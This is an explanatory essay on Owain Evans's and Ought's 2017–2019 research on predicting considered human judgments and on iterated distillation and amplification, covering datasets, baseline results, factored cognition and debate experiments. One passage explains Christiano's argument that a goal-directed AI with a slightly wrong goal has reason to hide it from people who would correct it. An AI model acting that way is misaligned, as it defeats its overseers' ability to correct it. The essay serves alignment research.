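# Owain Evans's work with Ought on deliberation and amplification, 2017 to 2019

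## Why did Evans and Ought want machines to predict considered human judgments?

To predict considered judgments, a machine learning system must forecast what a person would conclude about a question after long thought, although it has seen few such conclusions. Owain Evans, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the nonprofit Ought, had begun work on this problem by the autumn of 2016. They saw it as part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. The collaboration produced two documents. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) described an attempt to predict slow judgments from quick ones. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) explained the training method named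 in its title, IDA for short, and proposed three experiments on it.

### The people, the grants and the earlier papers

Evans worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) places FHI within the Oxford Martin School and the Faculty of Philosophy. Stuhlmüller had been a postdoctoral researcher in Noah Goodman's computational cognitive science lab at Stanford. He founded Ought to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* quotes this mission in explaining why the funder supported Ought.

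Ought listed Stuhlmüller as its president and a board member, and Evans and Paul Christiano as board members and collaborators. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had invented IDA, and Ought set out to test his ideas. He also donated his own money to Ought. Open Philanthropy, which he advised on technical matters, listed its trust in his judgment among its reasons for giving Ought a grant.

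Two grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, supported the research. The 2018 report acknowledges the first, 2015-144846, which was worth $227,212 according to the institute's *Inferring Human Values*. The 2019 document acknowledges the second, RFP2-178, which was worth $225,000 according to the institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023). Evans was the primary investigator on both, and his curriculum vitae lists Stuhlmüller as joint holder.

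The first grant began with the different question of how a machine could learn people's values from their behaviour. The usual technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people want from their actions by assuming that they act to get it, apart from random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people's mistakes are often systematic. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that treats mistakes as random can predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong.

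That paper addressed this by building the mistakes into its model of the person. One such mistake is time inconsistency. A person may choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then switch when the thirtieth day comes. Evans and colleagues modeled this by multiplying the value of an outcome at delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how steeply the person discounts the future. In one example, an agent walks through a small grid of streets three times, eating twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Theirs gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café, because a nearby doughnut shop can tempt an agent who set out for somewhere else.

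This works for mistakes that someone has already described and can put into a formula. In Davey's interview *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018), Evans gave an example where the right formula is unclear. You have promised to clean the house, but a friend invites you to a party at the last minute and you go. This could be a bias, or you could value living for the moment. Your behaviour alone doesn't show which, and Evans thought that telling biases from values in general was difficult or even impossible. If you had an evening to think it over, you could probably say more about your choice than an algorithm that only had data on your behaviour.

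By September 2016 the two men had turned to considered judgment directly. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, listed a project with David Krueger called "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals" among the first grant's ongoing projects. The 2018 report suggests that one might build an AI system that decides at every step as a human would, instead of giving it human goals. It cites the earlier preference papers for the proviso that the system must imitate people's *slow* judgments, since imitating their hasty decisions would also reproduce behavior such as smoking.

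### Fast and slow judgments

In the 2018 report, a fast judgment is one that most people can make easily in roughly 30 seconds or less. A slow judgment may need careful reasoning, research, experiments or discussion with other people. The distinction resembles the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2, the quick and deliberate modes of thought. But Evans and colleagues sort judgments by how long they take and whether they draw on outside information, not by the mental process involved, so a bit of quick analytical reasoning still counts as fast.

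Machine learning had done best on fast judgments. The report quotes a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Andrew Ng that if a typical person can do a mental task in under a second, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Much of what people would like to automate takes far longer, such as jurors' verdict in a criminal trial or a doctor's advice after a thorough examination.

The report's most detailed example is a student who wants video lectures for a thesis on recent Chinese history. A recommender system can rank lectures by how many people click on, like or share them, but those are mostly fast judgments. The student would rather have the opinion of another student who had found and checked the lecturer's sources. The two measures often agree, since an inaudible or off-topic lecture scores badly on both. But a lecture that sounds excellent and is full of errors can get many clicks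 and likes, even though a student who checked its sources would rate it poorly. Evans and colleagues call a target like clicks "subtly wrong" and count it among the causes of unreliable machine predictions.

The report points out that people use video sites to learn things or to prepare a business decision, and for those purposes the right target is still missing. It concedes that someone might argue that the sites exist to entertain and that clicks measure entertainment quite well. Davey adds that after the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci watched recordings of Donald Trump's rallies for her research, YouTube's autoplay began to offer her white nationalist propaganda and Holocaust denial. This is one viewer's experience, not a measurement of the system, but it shows the kind of failure Evans had in mind.

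### The argument about cheap signals

Evans set out the reasoning on 9 December 2017, at a workshop on aligned AI at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). His slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, begin with an agent that chooses whichever of several actions a person would approve of most after slow judgment, such as five days of thought. He writes this considered approval of an action *A* as *R\**(*A*). If the agent is a personal assistant, the person would consider how far the action advances the task, whether it respects safety constraints, and its possible long-term effects.

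The idea comes from Christiano, who calls such agents approval-directed. A goal-directed agent looks for actions that will bring about some outcome. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and picks the action with the highest rating. The drawback is that the agent's decisions can be no better than the overseer's ability to judge them. At chess, for example, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when better ones exist. But Christiano expected its failures to be milder. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide this from people who would correct it, whereas an agent whose overseer rated actions carelessly would act carelessly, and somebody would notice.

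A machine that predicts considered judgments is hard to build for two reasons. First, Evans describes the task as AI-complete, meaning that only a machine with general human-level ability could do it fully, since the judgments may rest on mathematics, scientific experiments or moral deliberation. Second, the training data would take a long time to collect. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* supposes that one judgment could take five hours of research. At that rate, a training set of a million labels, which is not large for machine learning, would take five million hours, or around 2,500 people working full time for a year.

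Many signals are easier to obtain than slow judgments. Evans lists people's quick judgments, advertising revenue, stock prices and rewards that engineers design by hand. An agent could be trained to score well on one of these instead, but he says the signal will eventually diverge from slow judgments. He acknowledges that this approach needs no expensive data, that standard methods apply more easily, and that the agent may do well by both measures at first because the two are correlated.

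The slides state this divergence without arguing for it, but it is easy to explain. Clicks correlate with quality across the lectures that people happen to have made. A system that searches hard for whatever earns the most clicks is no longer sampling from those lectures. The harder it searches, the more lectures it will find that earn clicks for reasons unrelated to quality. How soon and how badly this happens depends on the signal and the strength of the search, and the talk gives no figures for either.

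Evans therefore keeps the slow judgment as the agent's target and uses signals that are easier to collect as evidence about it. His running example is Mitt Romney's claim that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state government, not just slowed its growth. Suppose that Alice gives this a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after 320 seconds and 25% after 540. After days of research, she decides that it is false. Write *h*(*x*; *t*) for her guess about a statement *x* after time *t*, and *h\**(*x*) for her final view. The system must predict *h\**(*x*) and may use her early guesses to do so. It may also use those of another person, Bob, but the target is still what Alice would conclude.

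The early guesses can help both in training and in use. In training, they stand in for slow labels that would be impractical to collect in bulk, so the dataset can have many 20-second guesses and only a few final verdicts. In use, a new 20-second guess from Alice gives the system a human's first impression of a question it could not work out alone. However, a system that needs this guess cannot answer until a person has looked at the question. Evans listed prediction without any quick signals at the time of use as a direction for later work.

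All of this assumes that people's quick guesses help predict the judgments they would reach with more time. Evans and colleagues compare human thought to an "anytime" algorithm, which can give an answer whenever it is stopped and gives better answers the longer it runs. They acknowledge an exception for long calculations, where a person may have no idea of the result until the last line. The pilot data behind the talk and the later dataset behind the 2018 report were meant to test how well a machine could use quick guesses to predict considered judgments.

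Evans set a condition for the whole programme, that optimising for slow judgments should be *competitive* with optimising for easily collected signals on practical tasks, such as those of Apple's assistant Siri. By this he meant that the finished system should run at a similar speed, that its training set should be of similar size, and that training should not take, say, twenty times as long. The condition is demanding but sensible, because a company that can ship a product trained on clicks this year has little reason to wait for one trained on reflection. It also determines much of the research design, because a training set can match the size of a clicks dataset only if nearly all of its data is easy to collect.

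### Why not aim at the truth?

Evans himself asks why a machine should be trained on Alice's opinion of whether Romney's claim is true when it could be trained on the facts. He gives two answers. First, the judgments he ultimately cares about depend on people's preferences, so they have no objectively true answer for a machine to learn. Second, even in the political task, the labels are only the judgments of expert fact-checkers, some of which are wrong.

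The first reply seems stronger to me for the cases it covers. Whether a lecture is useful for a thesis depends partly on what the student already knows and wants, which a fact-checker can't determine. But the reply fits awkwardly with the research, because the tasks Evans and his collaborators chose, estimating quantities and checking political statements, do have right answers. They used these tasks as stand-ins, partly because known answers make certain experiments possible.

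The second reply applies to Alice too. If experts err after long research, so will she after her five days, and a machine that predicts her perfectly will repeat her errors. More time may not fix this. Christiano worried that very long reflection might shift a person's priorities in strange directions, and he was more comfortable with what someone would say after a few hours. Slow judgment is a better target than clicks, but it can still be mistaken, and the talk includes no claim to the contrary.

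### From slow judgments to distillation

Nobody at Ought expected machines in 2017 to predict such judgments accurately in all cases, so the more immediate aim was calibration, meaning that a system's confidence should match how often it is right, even on questions unlike those it trained on. A system that can recognize when its predictions are unreliable can ask a person for guidance or fall back on an action known to be safe.

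Ought also thought this work might help with IDA, which connects the 2018 report to the 2019 document. In IDA, "amplification" lets a person or a model reach better answers slowly, by breaking a problem into parts and getting help with each, and "distillation" trains a fast model to give the same answers in one go. Ought explains that amplification is weak at first, so the slow answers are close to what a person would reach by thinking for a while. The first distillation step is therefore much the same task as predicting slow judgments, and algorithms that predict those judgments well might show how to do distillation robustly.

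In later rounds, people produce the slow answers with help from earlier versions of the machine, and the overseer is supposed to grow more capable along with the system. This is the main argument for IDA in the abstract of the second grant, on the Future of Life Institute's page. The abstract also lists inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of the first grant, among the approaches that are "arguably not safely scalable", because an agent may stop being aligned once its cognitive resources exceed those of the human overseeing it.

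## What did the 2018 study collect and find, and why did its dataset fall short?

Testing whether quick guesses help predict considered judgments requires both from the same person on the same question. Evans and colleagues knew of many datasets of slow judgments, including film reviews, reviewers' scores for academic papers and verdicts in legal cases, but these included no quick judgments and did not show how long the slow ones had taken. So the group designed two tasks and collected its own data, first in a pilot and then in a larger study.

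### The two tasks

Fermi comparisons are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was good at rough estimates. A person decides, without looking anything up, whether one quantity is smaller than another. One question is whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Moscow has more than ten million people, so the answer is no if the angle is more than 1.5 degrees. Someone who notices this can answer in seconds, but it takes longer to start by working out the exact angle, which is 142.5 degrees.

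In the Politifact task, a person judges whether a statement by an American politician or journalist is true, and may search the web. One example is Mark Zaccaria's claim that James Langevin "voted to spend $3 billion for a jet engine no one wants". The verdict of the professional fact-checkers at the website PolitiFact counts as the correct answer, or ground truth.

In both tasks, people give the probability that a statement is true. Their score is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between their probabilities and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

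### The 2017 pilot

The pilot that Evans presented in December 2017 used 500 questions for each task, half of them true. The group recruited 250 people per task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, although another of his slides gives about 150 for Politifact, the task of judging political statements. Each worker answered a question four times, within 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds for Fermi and 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds for Politifact. Workers' bonuses depended on their squared error.

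On Fermi, accuracy (the share of answers on the right side of 50%) rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest. On Politifact, it rose only from 56% to 65%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 51% on Fermi and 52% on Politifact, so the quick guesses contained some information.

On Politifact, however, squared error tended to rise with time. People became more accurate but also more confident, and squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If everyone were completely certain, their mean squared error would be 0.35 with 65% of answers right and 0.21 with 79% right, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The workers were not all so certain, but the example shows how growing confidence could help on Fermi and hurt on Politifact.

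Most workers also left much of their time unused, and on Politifact even the most accurate fifth stopped improving after about 200 seconds. Still, the slower judgments seemed worth the time. Evans compared models trained on two datasets that took the same amount of human time to collect, one with nearly ten quick judgments for every slower one and the other with a little over two. He concluded that giving people time to calculate or do research helped the models.

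### The main study

The group dropped Mechanical Turk for the main study because it was hard to design a payment scheme that motivated workers to try, rather than answer 50% every time, without also tempting them to look up the Fermi answers. The group instead recruited volunteers from social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

These volunteers gave their judgments in three successive time windows. On Fermi, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 to reach a slow one. On Politifact, the windows were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. They therefore had at most four and a quarter minutes in total to reach a slow judgment on Fermi and eight minutes on Politifact, far less than the five days of thought in Evans's talk.

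The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and a third of the judgments were slow. The Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements.

### What the algorithms had to predict

Write *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) for the probability that user *u* gives to question *q* at time *t*, where *t* is 0 for fast, 1 for medium and 2 for slow. An algorithm's prediction of it is *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, *t*). If *T* is the set of question-user pairs in the test set, the algorithm must minimise

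(1/|*T*|) Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]²

where the sum runs over all the pairs in *T*. This is again a mean squared error, but the truth does not appear in it. An algorithm scores well by matching what people said, mistakes included.

Every fast judgment in the data came with a slow one, whereas a practical dataset would have few slow judgments. The group imitated this scarcity by hiding many of the slow judgments during training. "Light" masking hid the slow and medium judgments for 60% of question-user pairs and only the slow judgment for another 30%, so 10% kept their slow judgment. "Heavy" masking hid both for 90% and only the slow judgment for another 7%, so 3% kept their slow judgment.

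The way the group separated training and test data made the test rather different from the one in Evans's talk. For each slow answer in the test set, they removed the same person's medium answer to that question from the training data, and with 80% probability they removed the fast answer too. So in about four cases out of five, an algorithm had to predict a person's slow answer without knowing their quick guess, using only their answers to other questions and other people's answers to the same question. The results are therefore weaker evidence than one might expect of how well a person's quick guess predicts their slow judgment.

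The group tried several baselines, simple methods that later work should beat. Two came from collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of a film from other people's ratings:

- K-nearest-neighbours (KNN) bases its prediction on the answers of the most similar users.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes each user and each question by a short list of numbers, fitted so that the two lists together reproduce the known answers.

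Both methods treat Alice after 15 seconds and Alice after four minutes as two separate users, so they don't use the order of her answers. Neural collaborative filtering also learns a list of numbers for each user and question, but a neural network turns these into a sequence of answers over time. A linear version, which forces the answers to change at a constant rate, did slightly worse. Hierarchical Bayesian regression also tracks change over time, but it pools everyone's answers to a question without using the question's text or who gave each answer.

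Two "clairvoyant" predictors had access to the truth. One predicted that everybody would give the right answer with complete certainty. The other predicted the average answer people gave to true statements when a statement was true, and the average answer they gave to false statements when it was false.

| Mean squared error on slow answers | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, heavy |
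|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| KNN | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant, average answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Clairvoyant, full certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

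On unmasked Fermi data, the regression's error was 29% lower than that of always guessing 50%, but on Politifact it was only 10% lower. The group had expected neural collaborative filtering to do well, but it improved on the constant guess by about 1% on Fermi and 5% on Politifact.

Under heavy masking, which removed the slow answers from 97% of the pairs, the regression still beat the constant guess by 17% on Fermi. But fast and slow answers in this dataset were very similar, so an algorithm lost little by learning from fast ones. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the plan of training mostly on fast judgments.

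Predicting the full truth did much worse than guessing 50% because predictions were scored against people's considered answers, which could be uncertain or wrong. Suppose a statement is true and Alice, after thinking it over, gives it a probability of 0.7. A prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04, while a prediction of 1 is off by 0.3, for a squared error of 0.09. Predicting 1 is better only when Alice's answer is above 0.75. If she wrongly answers 0.2, predicting 1 gives a squared error of 0.64, compared with 0.09 for predicting 0.5.

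The last row of the table also shows the volunteers' own errors on these questions, 0.216 and 0.242, because the squared gap between a person's answer and the truth is the same whichever of the two we call the prediction. With up to eight minutes and a search engine, they did scarcely better on political statements than if they had always answered 50%, which would have given an error of 0.25. Such answers are poor stand-ins for the judgments that Evans wanted machines to predict.

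The group itself concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, and named three faults.

### Fast and slow answers were too alike

Volunteers often began at 50% and moved towards 0% or 100% with more time, but they seldom changed a confident first answer. Slow judgments were more accurate on average, though by less than the group had hoped. The study's design probably contributed to the small difference. Volunteers could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds. They were also revising an answer they had just given, and it was easiest to leave it alone.

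Evans and colleagues proposed a task that needs more thought and research, and in which each bit of work improves the answer slightly. Otherwise, people will do the extra work only if they are paid well.

At least one newer dataset records earlier and later judgments from the same people. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. For each prompt, four of them scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The dataset, which is available to AI safety researchers on request, contains both sets of scores, but the earlier ones are not fast judgments in the 2018 sense. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, or six minutes and then four minutes per proposal. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* made a similar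 estimate and doubted that ten minutes was enough to form a considered opinion.

Baig and colleagues measured how often other researchers, who had not taken part in the same discussion, agreed with a preference. They report a rise from 53% before discussion to 68% after it, but the second figure covers only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Among strongly confident preferences it rose from 59% to 68%, but these figures rest on only 76 and 65 comparisons, so chance could explain the difference. The extra deliberation therefore did not reliably bring people closer together, and the 2018 group might have had trouble even with a harder task.

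### Differences between people looked like noise

Collaborative filtering needs people to differ in stable ways. The researchers had expected some volunteers to do better on science questions and others on sport. To look for differences in overall skill, they grouped the volunteers by their error on a random half of the Fermi data and checked how each group did on the other half. Among the best two-thirds, the results were compatible with no difference in skill. The regression's success also suggests that the volunteers differed little, since it ignores who is answering.

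The dataset fell short partly because the answers contained little information. Volunteers chose from 20 probabilities, and tended to give easy questions 95–100% and hard ones 50–55%. The group suggested collecting many more answers per person, adding practice questions, and asking for something richer than a probability, such as a written review. They also suggested asking about matters where people's aims differ. They had begun a third task of this kind, in which researchers rated how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but volunteers supplied too little data.

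*TASTE* resembles this abandoned task, and its recorded discussions help to separate real differences from noise. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 6% to confusing text. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. The last two are stable differences that a model could learn. But when they showed models examples of researchers' preferences, only some models improved, and the models' written justifications often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

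Predicting individuals becomes possible with far more data, at least for simpler choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) gathered 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, or about 178 choices per person. They used these to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from a description of the experiment and the person's earlier choices in it. For people who were not in the training data, it gave the choices they made a typical probability of about 64% (converted from the average log-likelihood), compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

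*Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses a person's behaviour in one task to predict their choices in another. It did better than Centaur even when its training had included nothing like the new task, though the gains were smaller than on familiar kinds of task. So a record of someone's past behaviour can help a model predict their choices, which the 2018 group could not demonstrate. However, many of these choices are between gambles or slot machines, which people don't spend days researching.

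### The wording of the questions went unused

Some Fermi questions were much harder than others, and a good model should be able to predict the difficulty from the wording. The 2018 group tried several language models, but with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, it was difficult to train them without overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new cases. This matters because an algorithm that uses only other people's answers can't make predictions about a question nobody has answered yet. The group proposed collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments, or choosing a task where an already trained language model would help, such as one similar to judging the sentiment of a text.

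Later progress has done more to remove this fault than any other. Centaur was built on a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text, so it could make predictions about experiments that were not in its training data. Binz and colleagues deliberately left logical reasoning out of that data, then tested Centaur on questions modelled on the American law school admission test. It gave people's actual responses a typical probability of about 19%, up from 15% for Llama, which is a modest improvement on questions that take some thought. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur did worse than a specialised model on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must notice that the sorting rule has changed. Centaur had not trained on that test.

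A model can understand a text and still be bad at predicting what people think of it. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a clear and confident preference, and asked models to predict which proposal that researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

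Lack of research skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by the results of the experiments they designed, and the best model beat the human experts. Some failures in *TASTE* have more specific causes. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, although they had been told not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had been written for the same prompt. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it had more compute for reasoning.

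The 2018 results give a rough idea of how much predictions would have improved with better factual knowledge alone. The clairvoyant predictor that used average answers had the truth of every political statement, but no information about the individual or about how hard people found the question. Its error of 0.112 was 9% lower than the regression's. On Fermi its error was 13% higher, because the regression used other people's answers, which showed which questions they found hard. A current language model could combine both kinds of information. Ought published the questions, the human answers and the code, so anyone can try this on the original data.

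## How does iterated distillation and amplification train a model, and what must hold for it to work?

IDA is meant for tasks where people want a model to outperform them. People can't supply enough superhuman answers to train on, or score such answers often enough to guide the training. But they can solve easy versions of the task, and they have some idea of how to break a hard version into easier ones. In their 2019 document, Evans and colleagues explain how to use these two kinds of knowledge to train a model to solve the hard versions.

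### The training loop

Training starts with tasks sorted into classes *T*₀, *T*₁, …, *T*_N, each slightly harder for people than the one before. The training data consists of answers to the easiest tasks, *T*₀, and human demonstrations of how to split a task from *T*ₙ into a few tasks from *T*ₙ₋₁ and combine their answers into a solution. A model *M*, such as a neural network, learns to reproduce both. Together they give *M* the two parts of any recursive algorithm, a base case it can answer directly and a rule for reducing every other task towards that base case.

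Training then repeats two steps for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. **Amplification.** *M* splits each task *x* in *T*ₙ into tasks from *T*ₙ₋₁, answers each of those in a single call, and combines the results into a solution *y*.
2. **Distillation.** *M* trains on the pairs (*x*, *y*) until it can produce *y* from *x* in a single call.

After the first round, *M* can answer *T*₁ tasks directly, so a single split turns a *T*₂ task into tasks it can already do. People never have to solve anything harder than *T*₀. Evans and colleagues present learning base cases and splits as a first stage to keep the explanation simple, but they expect it to run alongside the loop in practice.

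AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, trains in much the same way as IDA. Its network suggests moves without searching, and a search through possible continuations calls the network many times to find better ones. The network then trains to predict what the search found, which makes the next search stronger. In IDA, decomposition takes the place of the search, and a learned model of human reasoning steps replaces the fixed simulator of the game.

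IDA differs from AlphaZero in having no external objective, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the key difference. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which gives AlphaZero a measure of whether it is improving. In IDA, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how people split questions and combine the results, so if they do this badly, the loop has no other signal to correct it.

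### Multiplying 384 by 19

The document's first example is a network that can already add and must learn to multiply large numbers. The base cases are single-digit products such as 9 × 8 = 72 and multiplications by ten such as 10 × 234 = 2,340. The demonstrations show how to break up a product, as in 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7.

For 384 × 19, the first split separates the hundreds from the rest:

384 × 19 = 300 × 19 + 84 × 19

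The second splits each of those products in turn:

300 × 19 = 300 × 10 + 300 × 9 = 3,000 + 2,700 = 5,700

84 × 19 = 80 × 19 + 4 × 19 = 1,520 + 76 = 1,596

Adding 5,700 and 1,596 gives 7,296. Of the four products at the second level, only 300 × 10 is a base case. The other three must be split further, as in 4 × 19 = 4 × 10 + 4 × 9.

Without distillation, a model could still split every problem this way, down to the bottom of the tree. With IDA, it would learn products like 84 × 19 in an earlier round. When it reached 384 × 19, it would split the problem once, into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, recall 5,700 and 1,596 with one call each, and add them. It would then train on the answer, 7,296, and eventually give it without splitting the problem.

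For multiplication the saving is modest, because two numbers of *n* digits need only *n*² single-digit products. Other problems grow much faster. The document's second example is the shortest path between two points *s* and *t* in a network of one-way links:

min-dist(*s*, *t*) = min { min-dist(*s*, *x*) + dist(*x*, *t*) : *x* has a link to *t* }

Finding the shortest route to *t* means finding the shortest route to each of its neighbours, adding the last link, and keeping the smallest total. If every point has two incoming links, the number of questions doubles with each step back from *t*, reaching 1,024 after ten steps and more than a million after twenty. In general, if each task splits into *b* parts and the tree is *d* levels deep, the bottom level has *b*^*d* tasks.

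Distillation is supposed to avoid this extra computation. If *M* can already give the correct distance to each neighbour, finding the distance to *s* takes one call per neighbour, however far away *s* is. Conventional programs save computation in a similar way by storing the answers to subproblems in a table. Christiano and colleagues compare methods of this family to the same technique with a neural network in place of the table. Unlike a table, however, a network may not return exactly the answers it was trained on.

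### The one implementation

When Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller were writing, Christiano and colleagues had published the only implementation of IDA. They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on five algorithmic tasks. They used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human who demonstrates decompositions.

| Task | Question | Decomposition | Calls to the algorithm |
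|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* repeats of a shuffle? | Do half the repeats, then the other half, plus one more if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the tree that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
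| Shortest path | How far is one point from another? | Find the first point on the route, ask how far it is from the target, and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

To reduce the demands on the human, they also trained a second model to imitate the algorithm's decisions. This imitator then did most of the splitting and combining that produced the main model's training data. It saw only questions and answers, never the whole network or shuffle. At first, the main model answered at random and learned only what the algorithm could work out without its help. Its answers to easy questions then made it possible to answer slightly harder ones, and so on up to problems with 64 elements.

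The experiments compared IDA with ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model sees correct answers to problems of every size. IDA solved all five tasks, needing at most modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while IDA used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition algorithm. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because IDA has to economise on human time.

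This shows that the loop can be stable even though the model trains on its own answers. But each task had a known decomposition that always works, and Christiano and colleagues trained a new model from scratch for each one. They say the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy decompositions. They also chose training questions that already covered every subquestion that would come up, which somebody would have to arrange for a realistic task.

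### Can people decompose every hard task?

Evans and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that people can split every task in *T*ₙ into tasks in *T*ₙ₋₁. Christiano and colleagues give reasons to think it less demanding than it sounds. The split need not be efficient, because the model can learn from it as long as ten copies together do even slightly better than one. The copies can also work one after another, without the office politics of a human team. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, some copies could estimate costs while others check how well each design serves particular groups of passengers. A person would then weigh the results.

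Ought tested the idea with people in place of models, under the name factored cognition. Ought (2018) defines this as breaking the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces that people can supervise without knowing the big picture. In its first experiments, participants split up a task, delegated the parts and assembled the solution, as IDA requires. Any task complex enough to be interesting turned out to need an extremely large tree of subtasks.

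In March 2019 Ought therefore switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers, which is often easier than producing them, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the setup. A judge must answer a question about a text, such as what a critic thinks of an album, but may read at most 650 characters, so never sees the whole review. Two experts who have read it propose different answers. One is honest, and the other tries to get the judge to accept a plausible falsehood. The judge may ask up to six further questions before choosing. Each question starts a new round, in which another judge chooses between the experts' two answers to it. This continues until a judge can choose without asking anything. The experts can lie about anything except what the text says and where it says it.

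If honest answers won reliably even against a very strong opponent, developers could reward a model for winning and expect it to learn honesty. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that honest answers won reliably, and it reported no figure for how often the honest expert won. Ought had hoped participants would develop good general strategies by playing, but they did not. They also made avoidable mistakes that could let the malicious expert win, so Ought planned to give the same question to several people and let them vote. The trees of subquestions were still too big. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for over two months without answering the original question. Ought responded by having the experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

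*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans 2020) describes a follow-up that used short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid. This exposed some of the false claims, but participants often disagreed, even when the whole argument had at most five steps. The researcher Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked whether this was Ought's final update, since it had discussed further experiments but no other update had followed.

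Later experiments at New York University had more success with a related design. Julian Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that competitive student debaters argued before a judge who had not read the story under discussion. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time. This is good evidence that a person can supervise experts who know more. It is weaker evidence for factored cognition, because one judge followed the whole debate instead of a small piece of it.

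None of these experiments refutes the assumption. The two months without an answer were partly due to scheduling volunteers, which models would not need. But reading an album review is far easier than the tasks IDA is meant for, and people had trouble factoring even the evaluation of it.

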